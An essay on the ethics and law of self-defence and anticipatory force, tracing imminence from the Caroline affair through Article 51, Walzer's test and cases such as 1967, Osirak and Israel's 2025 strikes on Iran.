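# Imminence, pre-emption and preventive action against threats that do not yet exist

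## Self-defence and its conditions

Self-defence is the use of force to protect oneself or another person against an unlawful attack. Strict pacifists reject it, but nearly everyone else, in law and in ordinary morality, accepts that it can be right within limits. One limit, which lawyers and philosophers call imminence, is that the attack must normally be happening already or be about to happen. States that use force face a similar condition. This requirement is hardest to accept when the feared harm is enormous and waiting might mean losing the chance to stop it.

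A simple example illustrates the other terms. Ruth is locking up a shop late one night when a man who blames her for the loss of his job lunges at her with a knife and misses. The street is empty, the door behind her is already locked, and she is holding the iron pole she uses to pull down the shutter. As he raises the knife again, she breaks his arm with the pole, and he drops the knife.

Defensive force is necessary only if no less harmful means would avert the threat. If a woman who breaks an attacker's arm could instead have stepped inside and locked the door, breaking his arm was unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses several complications. Only options that the defender has, and has evidence of, seem to count, which would exclude an expert karate blow if she knows no karate and a hidden trapdoor if she has never heard of it. The odds of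 survival also matter. If killing an attacker gives the victim a 90 per cent chance of survival and breaking his arm gives her 10 per cent, killing him looks necessary. If breaking his arm gives her a 70 per cent chance, killing him may not be.

Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the harm averted. Breaking an attacker's arm to prevent a stabbing is clearly proportionate. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who can stop an angry acquaintance from slapping her only by killing the acquaintance with a flamethrower. The force is necessary to stop the slap, but it is disproportionate and plainly wrong. Force can also be proportionate but unnecessary, as when someone kills a would-be murderer whom a broken arm would have stopped.

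English law deals with both conditions under the heading of reasonable force. In *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, the questions are whether any force was needed and whether the force used was reasonable. Jurors answer both on the facts as the accused honestly believed them to be, and they do not expect a frightened person to measure her response exactly. Householders who face an intruder get some extra latitude, but grossly disproportionate force is never reasonable.

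The imminence condition permits defensive force only when an attack is about to happen. Its exact meaning is disputed. In a criminal judgment of March 2025, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales described as conventional and correct a trial judge's direction that an ongoing attack is one that has physically begun, and an imminent attack is one "likely to occur at any moment". *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) gives the usual American formula, under which a person may use force that he reasonably believes necessary to protect himself against an imminent and unlawful attack. Most American states make necessity and imminence separate legal requirements. A smaller group follows the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, which requires force to be "immediately necessary" against violence "on the present occasion".

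Necessity and imminence are separate conditions, though they usually occur together and are easily confused. Allhoff illustrates the difference with a Florida case. A taxi driver had just driven a drunken passenger home when the man advanced on him with a knife. The driver, still at the wheel, shot him dead. The attack was imminent, but the shooting was unnecessary because the driver could have driven away. Florida law at the time required him to retreat, but Allhoff writes that he would have been acquitted under the stand-your-ground statute that followed.

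The last term, liability, concerns the attacker more than the blow that stopped him. A person is liable to defensive harm when he has lost his ordinary right against it through his own conduct. Ruth's attacker has no complaint against her, so he cannot claim compensation for his arm, and he may not hit back on the ground that she is now a danger to him. Liability also affects the other conditions. Suppose a victim can save her life either by pushing her attacker off a ledge, which will break his leg, or by jumping off herself, which will break her arm. Most people think she may push him, although a broken leg is the worse injury. A common explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less when the defender compares her options.

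### Four stages of a threat

Ruth acted against a man who had already lunged at her. We can change the case so that the danger is just as great but further in the future.

| Stage | Ruth's situation | Name for force at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | The man has lunged once and is raising the knife again | Ordinary self-defence |
| Attack about to start | He has drawn the knife and is walking towards her | Pre-emptive force |
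| Plan in preparation | It is Wednesday; he has bought a knife and told a friend that he will be at the shop on Friday | Preventive force |
| Danger that nobody has planned | No one means her harm, but she locks up alone every night in a street where robberies happen | Preventive force |

A defender uses pre-emptive force against an attack that is about to begin, and preventive force against a threat that may arise later but is not yet imminent. Writers on war apply the same terms to states, and Dipert's *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* places preventive war within a wider class of "anticipatory" wars. In law, anticipatory self-defence is the claim that a state may use defensive force before an armed attack has begun. Vergara's *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* contends that pre-emptive and preventive war differ in how certain the coming violation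 of rights is, rather than how soon it would occur.

Certainty matters even at the first stage, because every defender acts on a prediction. Alexander (2011) points out in *Self-Defense* that self-defence always comes before the act it is meant to prevent. Ruth can do nothing about the lunge that missed, and she breaks the man's arm because of what she expects him to do next. Alexander complains that almost nobody in the very large literature on self-defence has asked how probable the expected attack must be. The omission matters little when the attacker is a yard away with a raised knife, but it is serious when the threat is a plan that the planner may still drop.

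The law is fairly settled when an attack is about to start. The CPS guidance explicitly allows people to defend themselves before the first blow. States formally have a similar permission, though international lawyers disagree about how strictly to read it and about the wording derived from the *Caroline* incident of 1837. In 2004, a panel of 16 former heads of state, ministers and officials reporting to the United Nations reaffirmed that a state may defend itself "pre-emptively when an attack is imminent".

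On the Wednesday before a planned attack, Ruth's position is much weaker. The trial judge in the English case also directed that citizens must leave the use of force to the police wherever officers, if called, could do what is necessary. If the police will not help, a threatened person may still take reasonable steps, but her right to use force is "much more closely circumscribed". The appeal judges thought this addition might have been unnecessary but found no misdirection in it. Its main idea came from Lord Hoffmann's 2006 speech in a case about people who had broken the law to stop their own state from waging an unlawful war.

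On Wednesday, then, necessity usually fails along with imminence, because Ruth can call the police. But if no officer will come and she cannot leave town, hitting the man on Wednesday may be the only thing that would save her on Friday. Force may then be necessary even though the attack is not imminent, the reverse of the taxi driver's case. Allhoff argues that necessity should be enough in such cases, and he counts a handful of American jurisdictions that already take this view. Theorists disagree about what purpose the further demand for imminence serves. The Model Penal Code goes part of the way. Its commentary would let a victim disable an assailant who is leaving to fetch reinforcements, although no blow is coming at once, if that is the only way to avoid an attack by overwhelming numbers. The Code still requires that the attack belong to the present occasion, and an attack two days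 off hardly seems to.

If nobody has yet planned the danger, it is also unclear whom Ruth could hit. Some young man in the street might become a robber next year, but he has done nothing yet. The same difficulty arises between states. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, considers soldiers who are based at home, equipped only for defence, not mobilised and without any plan of war. On the traditional view soldiers lose their immunity because they threaten others, and these soldiers threaten nobody. Calling them a conditional threat, because they would fight if someone invaded, would also make a conditional threat of every civilian who would take up arms against an invader, so it would no longer distinguish combatants from everyone else.

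### Liability and lesser evil

A defender who harms someone can offer two different justifications. One is that the person harmed was liable. The other, the lesser-evil justification, is that he was not liable and kept his right against harm, but that harming him averted a much greater harm. In the standard illustration, from Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side-track, where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right against harm, so if switching the trolley is permissible, it is because saving five lives outweighs that right.

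Because the right survives, a lesser-evil justification requires the good to exceed the harm by a wide margin, so killing one person to save two would not obviously be justified. Many philosophers think the victims, or those they leave behind, are owed compensation, and some think the workman may even fight to stop the switch being thrown. None of this applies to Ruth's attacker. A lesser-evil argument also could not explain why she may kill him if nothing less would save her, since one person would be killed to save one other.

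When a defensive act harms both an attacker and a bystander, its proportionality therefore has to be judged twice. Ruth might be able to stop the knife only by pushing over a loaded trolley of stock, which would injure both the attacker and a passer-by. Philosophers, following McMahan, call the limit on harm to the attacker narrow proportionality and the limit on harm to the passer-by wide proportionality. The wide limit is much stricter than the narrow one, under which many people think a victim may kill several members of a murderous gang to save her own life. Liability can even matter more than the total amount of harm. In a later essay, McMahan holds that a victim should break the arm of the person threatening her rather than cause a bystander a smaller injury.

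Philosophers have long disputed what makes someone liable. On a culpability account, the person must be to blame for the threat. Thomson's causal account requires only that he will violate the victim's rights unless she stops him, so even a man blown down a well by the wind is liable if he is about to crush the person at the bottom. The responsibility account, which McMahan defends, lies between them. It requires that the person be morally responsible for an unjust threat, but not that he be to blame for it. McMahan imagines a villain who implants a device in a kidnapped woman's brain that forces her to hunt you down. The villain is now bedridden, unable to call her off and dependent on a respirator. You can survive either by shooting the woman or by escaping in the villain's car, which runs only on the battery that powers his respirator. McMahan holds that if you kill either of them, it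 must be the villain, because he made it so that somebody has to die, even though only the woman now threatens you.

If that is right, being dangerous now is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The villain, however, has already acted, and the threat he created is under way. The man who has bought a knife to use on Friday has done less, and the person who might commit a robbery next year has done nothing.

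### Harm, risk and harmless precaution

Ruth has other ways to deal with the street where robberies happen. She could attack a stranger who looks suspicious, which would harm him. She could let a fierce dog loose on the pavement while she locks up, which would probably harm nobody but would put every passer-by at some risk of a bite. Or she could fit a better lock and arrange to leave with a colleague.

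The dog needs justifying, and the passers-by have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. Risks of this kind are common, and most are acceptable. McMahan gives the example of a careful driver, who acts permissibly but knows that cars sometimes go out of control. If hers does so through no fault of her own, he regards her as responsible for the danger to the pedestrian in its path. Jonathan Quong disagrees. He argues that careful driving benefits people so much overall that nobody has a right that others refrain from it, and that an unlucky driver keeps her usual protection against harm. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people in the driver's position "minimally responsible" threateners, and includes among them those who had good grounds to believe that a risky activity would hurt no one but were wrong. All three ask what an unlucky risk-taker is liable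 to afterwards. Whether she may impose the risk in the first place depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what the activity achieves, and what claims the exposed people have against it.

Ruth does not need to justify the lock as self-defence, because it takes nothing from anyone and endangers no one. It overrides no one's rights, so she need not show that anyone has forfeited them. She may fit it ten years before any robber thinks of her shop, even if that wastes her money. The imminence condition restricts what she may do to other people, so it applies to a precaution only once the precaution starts to endanger them, as it would if she wired the shutter to the mains.

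Some people argue that building very powerful AI soon, despite its dangers, would protect humanity from later catastrophes, such as pandemics and wars that have not begun. On the distinctions above, such a project differs from a harmless precaution because it would impose a risk on a great many people, nearly all of whom threaten nobody, to avert harms that are not yet imminent.

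## The Caroline standard and what counts as imminent

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote in the seventeenth century that a danger must be immediate before anyone may use force against it. Lawyers now usually trace the rule for states to a later dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces burned on the Niagara River in December 1837.

### The raid and the letters

Rebellions against British rule broke out in Canada that November, and many Americans near the border wanted them to succeed. After a failed march on Toronto, the rebel leader William Lyon Mackenzie fled to Buffalo, New York. He found recruits there and occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the river, with more than 500 men. They fired a cannon at the Canadian shore. According to *"Sinking" the Caroline* (2003), a legal commentary on the affair, the shots damaged a few houses and killed a horse.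 President Van Buren wanted to stay neutral, but his marshal in northern New York told him that only an armed force could stop supplies from reaching the rebels.

The *Caroline* carried some of those supplies. Colonel McNab, the local British commander, watched her on 29 December and decided to destroy her at Navy Island, in Canadian territory. By nightfall she had returned to the American side and tied up at Fort Schlosser, but he sent his men after her anyway. They boarded her at about midnight, set her on fire and cast her adrift above the falls. Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* reports two deaths, while *"Sinking" the Caroline* names only one man, Amos Durfee.

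The American Secretary of State, John Forsyth, protested in January 1838. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, answered that the boat was "piratical" and that Britain had acted in self-defence. The British also produced an affidavit from an American whom the raiders had captured. Forcese's *Impasse* reports that he had heard the watch tell the boat's company to sleep well, because they would be ferrying more men the next day. Forsyth was not persuaded, and the Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod* records that the American minister in London formally demanded redress in May. The matter then rested until 1840, when New York arrested McLeod, a British subject, and charged him with murder and arson for his supposed part in the raid. Britain replied that the raid had been an official act, for which no American court could try him, and the two countries came close to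 war. A New York court eventually acquitted McLeod, who had an alibi.

His arrest led Daniel Webster, the new Secretary of State, to write the letter that lawyers still quote. Webster told Fox on 24 April 1841 that nations have a right of self-defence, as individuals do, but that only "a clear and absolute necessity" could justify hostile acts inside a country at peace. Britain would have to prove that necessity, which Webster did not believe had existed. On 27 July 1842 he sent the main passages to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had appointed to settle this and several other disputes. Ashburton replied the next day. On the usual account he accepted Webster's statement of the principle and came close to an apology, without admitting that the raid had violated the principle. Webster wrote back on 6 August and repeated that any exception for self-defence must stay within his formula. In September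 1842 The Spectator reported that the correspondence had brought the question "to a compromise".

### Webster's formula

Webster required Britain to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that its men "did nothing unreasonable or excessive" after entering American territory.

The word "imminent" does not appear in Webster's formula. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, points out that Webster's adjectives describe the need to act, not the attack. In a 2017 speech, the British Attorney General mistakenly quoted the formula as a description of a threatened attack. The difference matters because the need to act can become urgent well before the attack is due, as it did for Ruth on the Wednesday.

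A need is "instant" if it exists when the state uses force, so a government that expects to need force next year does not yet meet this condition. "Overwhelming" is harder to define because Webster did not say how great the need must be. In his letter, the need has to outweigh another country's right to its own territory. Kearley observes that if "overwhelming" meant a threat to national survival, a country might not be allowed to fight off an invasion of its own uninhabited land.

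"No choice of means" is a strict form of the ordinary necessity condition. Britain would have had to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough. "No moment for deliberation" adds time pressure, and here Webster asked whether the raiders could have waited for daylight. Taken literally, the phrase would rule out almost any planned operation. McNab had time to think, since he chose his target during the day, changed his plan when the boat moved and attacked at midnight. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) cites the political scientist Michael Doyle, who finds virtually no use of force in history that meets all of Webster's demands.

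The rule against excess concerns how a state acts once it has a reason to act. Webster complained that the raiders attacked in the dark while unarmed men slept on board, and that they did not try to separate the innocent from the guilty. Lawyers commonly derive the proportionality condition for states from this part of the letter.

### Whether Webster stated a general rule

Webster was writing about a raid into a neutral country, during a fight that had already begun. Both facts give some reason to doubt that he laid down a rule about striking first.

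The rebels had seized British territory and fired on the shore before McNab acted. O'Meara finds Forcese's history of the affair compelling on this point, and thinks the raid may be better understood as a response to an ongoing attack than as an attempt to prevent a future one. The raiders also wanted to stop the next boatload of men, but a defender who responds to an attack is nearly always trying to prevent further attacks.

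Kearley argued in 1999 that Webster set severe conditions because he had in mind the use of force inside a neutral country. In 1841, Kearley writes, states needed no legal justification for going to war, and nobody doubted that a state could fight invaders on its own soil. States did need a justification for violent acts in peacetime, above all inside a country that had done them no wrong. Kearley supports this with textbooks from the nineteenth century. American ones mostly discussed the *Caroline* in their chapters on neutral countries, and British ones discussed it under self-preservation, but both tied Webster's words to the violation of another state's territory. Kearley finds the formula treated as a rule for all self-defence only in the early 1960s, when Humphrey Waldock rewrote the chapter on force in a standard textbook and Rosalyn Higgins published a study of the United Nations.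 He thinks a 1938 article by Robert Jennings prepared the way. Jennings called the case the *locus classicus* of the law of self-defence, in a passage that was really about intervention abroad.

This history is persuasive, but it weakens the imminence requirement less than one might expect. Kearley wants to keep Webster's formula for anticipatory self-defence and for raids into blameless countries. He objects only to its use against a state that has already invaded. *"Sinking" the Caroline* goes further and denies that the letters created any doctrine. Webster and Ashburton were on cordial terms and badly needed a compromise to avoid war, and the International Court of Justice has held that states do not make a customary rule merely by declaring that they recognise it.

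Others argue that the formula does state customary international law, the body of rules that arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. They can accept most of Kearley's history, because later practice can turn an old diplomatic letter into law. The Nuremberg tribunal relied on the formula when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The judges found that no landing was imminent and that the invasion might at most have prevented an Allied occupation at some future date. In 1981 Britain used Webster's words to condemn Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. In 1992 *Oppenheim's International Law*, the classic English-language treatise, then co-edited by Jennings, stated that the *Caroline* correspondence had aptly set out the basic elements of the right of self-defence.

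This later record is better evidence of a rule than the letters of 1842, but it is still rather thin. The Nuremberg judges were applying the law as it stood before the United Nations existed, and both they and the British government were judging someone else's use of force. A state provides stronger evidence of a rule when it accepts the same limit on its own use of force.

### Article 51

Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, states may not use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Most of the dispute over the article concerns the condition "if an armed attack occurs".

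One school reads Article 51 of the UN Charter literally. Josef Kunz wrote in 1947 that an imminent attack "does not suffice", and Deeks places Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup on the same side. They have reasons beyond the wording. It is much easier to tell whether an attack has happened than to agree on whether one was coming. The literal rule also leaves other dangers to the Security Council, which may authorise force against a mere "threat to the peace". And if states may strike first, each has a reason to strike before the other does. One objection is that no government will wait for the first missile if it could have destroyed the launcher. Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes use force against what looks like an offensive operation before any attack has resulted.

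Other lawyers rely on the word "inherent". Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that the Charter preserved the right of self-defence that states already had, including the right to act against an imminent danger. This would allow pre-emptive force, which a 2004 UN panel also accepted. The argument has a weakness, because states in Webster's day could go to war for any reason they liked, and nobody thinks the Charter preserved that freedom. Lawyers who rely on "inherent" therefore have to explain why one part of the old law survived and another did not.

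O'Meara finds that most scholars now seem to accept a right to act against imminent attacks, but that state practice is inconclusive. Britain, the United States, Australia, India and Japan are among the states that have recently asserted or recognised the right, while several others reject it. In 2019 Israel defended a strike in Syria as a way to stop an imminent drone attack, which it blamed on Iran. Iran denounced the strike but, in the same dispute, expressly recognised a right to defend itself against an imminent attack by Israel. The International Court of Justice declined to decide the question in 1986 and 2005, though in 2005 it held that states may not go beyond Article 51 to protect "perceived security interests".

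Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, takes a position between the literal school and its opponents. He accepts that self-defence requires an armed attack, but holds that the attack begins before the first shot, once the attacker has committed itself "in an ostensibly irrevocable way". He calls force at that point interceptive self-defence. On this view the defender is stopping an attack that has already begun, so it does not need to claim a right to act early.

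Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, argues that interceptive self-defence is not really a third position. If the enemy has launched missiles that it cannot recall, the attack is physically under way, and even a strict reading of Article 51 can allow a response. If enemy troops are marching towards the border, their commanders can still order them back, however settled the plan looks, so force against them is anticipatory. Lubell's logic seems right, but Dinstein's idea of interceptive self-defence may still help a government decide, because it directs attention to what the attacker has done, which is easier to prove than what the defender feared.

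### Contextual imminence

Lawyers who accept force against imminent attacks have no authoritative legal definition of "imminent". Lubell finds two recurring ideas, that the attack must be close in time and that it must be a specific attack someone is preparing. The International Court of Justice relaxed the condition about time in a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia involving an environmental danger, allowing that a distant peril might count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Lubell is wary of applying this to war, because scientific evidence about the environment is a better basis for prediction than guesses about a government's intentions.

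O'Meara uses the name "contextual imminence" for an approach on which closeness in time is only one consideration. Others are how grave the attack would be, whether the enemy has the capability and the intent to carry it out, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. The best-known version comes from Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, who published sixteen principles in 2012 on self-defence against armed groups that are not states. In the eighth he proposed that a government consider all the relevant circumstances, including:

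- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- the likely scale of the attack, and the harm it would do if nobody acted;
- the likelihood of later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to others.

The United States adopted this list in 2016, and Britain and Australia followed in 2017. Drone strikes explain much of its appeal. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in Syria, and Britain told the Security Council that he had been planning and directing imminent attacks on the United Kingdom. A government can seldom prove that such a man was about to attack on the day it found him, but it can more easily show that his group had attacked before and that he might not be found again.

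Critics complain that Bethlehem did not explain how much each factor should count, so a government can make up for weak evidence on one with strong evidence on another. It is also unclear whether the list applies between states. If it does, gravity matters most, because a nuclear attack would be so much worse than any other. Lubell points out that a government may strike when no attack was coming or hold back when one was, and that holding back does far more harm if the weapons are nuclear. A government that normally wants to be 95 per cent certain might therefore act at 80 per cent. Lubell thinks this may be unavoidable, but he insists that the estimate must be about a specific attack, and that a general fear of what a hostile country might one day do with its weapons is not enough.

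O'Meara argues that contextual imminence amounts to necessity. The last of Bethlehem's factors shows this most clearly, since a government that asks whether it will have a later opportunity is asking whether it needs to use force now. In O'Meara's view, a state may act early if it could not defend itself effectively by waiting and if force is, at that time, the only reasonable means of countering a positively identified future attack. This test is much looser than Webster's, but it still excludes force against a latent threat, however grave.

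Lubell would treat imminence and necessity as separate conditions. A state may claim that it has to use force now against an attack that is years away, but he doubts that any state could justify the claim, because too much can change in the meantime, including the chance of preventing the attack without force. In practice, his position is close to O'Meara's. Both require an identifiable attack, and they disagree mostly about which condition should limit the use of force.

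### Oakley's three conditions

The proposal that Oakley, in *Through the Looking Glass*, made in 2020 would remove the imminence test altogether. Thomas Oakley is a retired US Army lawyer who taught at West Point. He was responding to the argument over the American killing of the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani, which had centred on whether Soleimani was about to attack. He returned to the subject in April 2026 in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). Like O'Meara, he holds that Webster was describing necessity. A border skirmish may be imminent without calling for a military answer, he argues, while a more distant threat may soon become impossible to stop. He would allow a state to use force in self-defence on three conditions:

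1. Another state or group has threatened or committed an armed attack, or "measures tantamount" to one.
2. Alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable.
3. Competent intelligence indicates that an armed response is presently required to protect national security interests.

He keeps Webster's rule against excessive force, and he expects the government to explain in public how it met each condition.

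These conditions might not stop a government that had already decided to use force. Suppose that a state has been on bad terms with its neighbour for ten years. The neighbour supports militias that attack the state's troops, and it is building missiles. Oakley would probably find the first condition met, since he counts a pattern of attacks through proxies, and even a programme of sufficiently destructive weapons "begins to satisfy" it if the owner has the intent and capability to use them. The neighbour has also broken several agreements with the state. Oakley treats such a record as evidence that diplomacy is impracticable, and for him it does not matter that the state strikes soon after the latest talks. The state's intelligence service then reports that in two years the neighbour will have so many missiles that it will be too dangerous to attack. Oakley calls this "strategic immunity",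 and he accepts that it can make force necessary now, without any evidence that the neighbour is planning a strike. This is a version of the last-opportunity argument, which is familiar from debates about striking Iran.

Many long rivalries would fit this example in full. The conditions would still rule out attacking a neighbour that had threatened nobody, or going to war without having considered diplomacy. In 2020 Oakley applied them to John Bolton's February 2018 case for striking North Korea and concluded that the United States still had a choice of means. But he reached this conclusion partly with hindsight. The summit he relied on took place in April 2018, two months after Bolton wrote, and a government that looked only at the earlier record of failed agreements could easily have decided that talking was useless.

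The *Caroline* case is a good test of Oakley's conditions, because he presents them as a restatement of Webster's. The rebels had taken British territory and fired on the shore. There is some indication that the British asked the governor of New York for help and got none, and the American marshal thought that only an armed force would stop the supplies. According to the captured man, more men were to cross the next day. Britain seems to satisfy all three conditions, yet Webster concluded that the necessity had not existed. He had asked, among other things, why the raiders could not have waited for daylight or seized the boat. Oakley could reply that his second condition and his rule against excess cover those questions, but they would do so only if applied as strictly as Webster did, and Oakley's own illustrations are much more lenient.

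Oakley also answers the charge that his test invites abuse. He argues that a government willing to invent a necessity would invent an imminent attack just as readily. This is a fair answer about governments that lie, but a government that sincerely believes its own forecast is a harder problem. Outsiders can often check a claim that an attack is imminent, because armies have to move and missile crews have to prepare their missiles, but nobody can check in the same way a prediction that a rival will be beyond reach in two years. Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, adds that a state that waits until an attack is imminent is more likely to learn what its adversary really intends.

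The third condition also has a legal difficulty, because it permits force to protect "national security interests", which is very close to what the International Court of Justice ruled out in 2005. Oakley suggests that the duty to report to the Security Council would restrain a reckless state, since it could expect a stern rebuke there or in the General Assembly. But the rebuke would come only after the state had used force. The General Assembly cannot order a state to stop, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto a resolution ordering it to do so.

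## Pre-emptive war and preventive war

A pre-emptive war is fought to forestall an attack that is about to come. Writers in the just war tradition, the long debate about when a state may rightly go to war, generally accept some pre-emptive wars but are much more suspicious of preventive ones. Lawyers use the words in a similar way. Deeks defines preventive self-defence as force against a serious future threat when nobody can tell when or where the attack will come. She says force can also be preventive when the state using it has no credible evidence that the other side has both the ability and the intent to attack.

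### Walzer's test

The most influential modern account is the political theorist Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (first published in 1977). Walzer's argument starts with the soldiers who would be killed. If an army is ready for war and in position to attack, its soldiers are already the instruments of an aggressive plan, and the state they threaten is justified in fighting them. But if a country might become dangerous one day, its soldiers are only doing what soldiers everywhere do, and a state that attacks them kills people who have not threatened it. Walzer therefore rejects any attack that does not respond to "the willful acts of an adversary".

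He contrasts his view with that of Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist. Vattel looked for past signs of a neighbour's rapacity and ambition, for growth in its power, and for a refusal to give securities about its future conduct. Walzer thinks a state may strike first only when it faces a "sufficient threat", by which he means three things together:

1. The adversary has shown a manifest intent to injure.
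2. It is actively preparing, to a degree that makes the intent a positive danger.
3. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly magnify the risk.

Boasts and insults by political leaders do not prove hostile intent. An ordinary arms race does not count as preparation unless one side breaks a formally or tacitly agreed limit. Even some violence may not count, because a state that keeps its attacks small may be offering "to quarrel within limits". Alliances, mobilisations, troop movements, border incursions and naval blockades only sometimes show hostile intent, and Walzer thinks nobody can list in advance when they do.

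Walzer's standard is clearly looser than Webster's. Webster required a necessity that left "no moment for deliberation", while Walzer describes a period in which a government can still make choices but feels them narrowing. He acknowledges moving the line away from the point of imminent attack. His standard still excludes the preventive war Vattel would have allowed, because a rival's past behaviour and growing strength are not enough without current preparations for war.

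The two ways of drawing the line sometimes give different results. On Wednesday, when the man has bought a knife but does not mean to come until Friday, Ruth can meet all three of Walzer's conditions if no police officer will help her. Anyone who draws the line at imminence would call her action preventive, but Walzer's objection to prevention does not apply, because she would be responding to something the man has done. Walzer adds that a state can usually act earlier than a person in a settled society, since it has no police to call.

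Walzer also offers a general formula, under which a state may use force against threats of war when doing nothing would "seriously risk" its territory or independence. A government could abuse this formula by quoting it without the three conditions, since almost any hostile state with powerful weapons poses a serious risk to another state's independence.

### Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967

Walzer's own example is the Six Day War. In mid-May 1967, Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. United Nations observers said almost at once that the reports were false, but on 14 May Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began a large build-up in the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the United Nations force from the Sinai and the Gaza Strip. On 22 May President Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said for years that it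 would treat this as a cause of war. On 29 May Nasser announced that Egypt's goal in a war would be to destroy Israel. The next day Jordan agreed to place its army under Egyptian command if war came. Syria already had a similar arrangement, and Iraq joined on 4 June. Israel attacked on 5 June.

All of this was public at the time and is strong evidence for the first two conditions. The third depended on the makeup of the two armies. Egypt could keep a large force of long-term regulars on the border indefinitely, while Israel could match it only by calling up reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long. Diplomacy might have solved the problem, but the Western powers were unwilling to put pressure on Egypt, and Walzer thinks each day of talks left Israel more isolated. He concludes that Israel's strike was a clear case of legitimate anticipation, although he grants that the necessity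 was not "instant and overwhelming".

The later evidence is less favourable to Israel. In the first hours of the war, Israel did not admit that it had struck first. It later published captured Egyptian documents that included plans to invade the Negev, but Walzer thinks these were probably plans for a counter-attack or for a strike at some later time. He thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war, because Nasser would almost certainly have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army on the border without fighting.

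Walzer keeps his verdict anyway. Nasser may not have intended to attack in June, but he did intend to put Israel in danger, and his military moves served no more limited aim. The test is therefore more permissive than it first looks, since a state can meet it by striking an enemy who was not going to attack, as long as that enemy deliberately created the danger. One may also object that Israel's urgency came partly from its dependence on reservists, so a state with a different army would have had to wait longer. Walzer accepts this, saying that the time limit on diplomacy would have no relevance to other kinds of states and armies.

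### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel would be their target. It also made a simple form of the last-opportunity argument, saying that it had to bomb the reactor before it was running or give up the option, because bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

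The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States voted for the resolution, and Brian Finucane's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026) quotes its explanation. The United States said it had seen no evidence that Iraq had launched an attack or was planning one, and that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for defensive force.

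Walzer's test gives the same answer. Israel could make a reasonable case on the first condition, since Iraq had fought it in 1948 and never signed an armistice. Israel's argument about fallout was relevant to the third. But the second condition fails, because Iraq had no bomb, no fuel for one and no forces preparing to attack, and international inspectors had reported no breach of its nuclear obligations.

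After the Gulf war of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which showed that Israel had been right to suspect Saddam Hussein of wanting a bomb. But Iraq had greatly expanded its secret effort after Israel's 1981 strike, and historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi weapon or made Iraq try harder. The strike was preventive even if Israel's forecast was correct and the bombing worked, because in 1981 Iraq had not begun to do what Israel feared.

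### Iran, June 2025

On the night of 12 June 2025, some 200 Israeli aircraft began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, air defences, missile stores, military commanders and nuclear scientists. The Israeli army called the operation "preemptive". Its spokesperson said that Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon and that this, together with Iranian leaders' threats to destroy Israel, created an imminent threat to Israel's existence. Press reports described Israeli intelligence that Iran, while negotiating with the United States, was preparing to test the assembly of a weapon. Israel's ambassador to the United Nations also claimed to have indications that Iran planned to attack on several fronts soon.

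The United States joined on 22 June by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the US Mission to the United Nations called the strikes collective self-defence of Israel and said they aimed to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme.

Israel had a better case here than it had in 1981. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at it in April and October 2024, both times after Israel had killed senior Iranian or allied figures. In February 2025 an Iranian general promised a third attack "at the right time" that would wipe Israel out. On 12 June the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is relevant to Walzer's second condition because he counts a military build-up as a threat if it breaks an agreed limit.

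But a state that builds a weapon in breach of a treaty is still some way from preparing to use it. Of Israel's claims, only the ambassador's concerned an attack that Iran was planning. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, wrote within hours that Israel had produced no evidence of an imminent attack and that the operation was almost certainly illegal. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany defended the operation as an escalation in a war that had already begun, but they agreed with Milanovic that preventive self-defence is unlawful.

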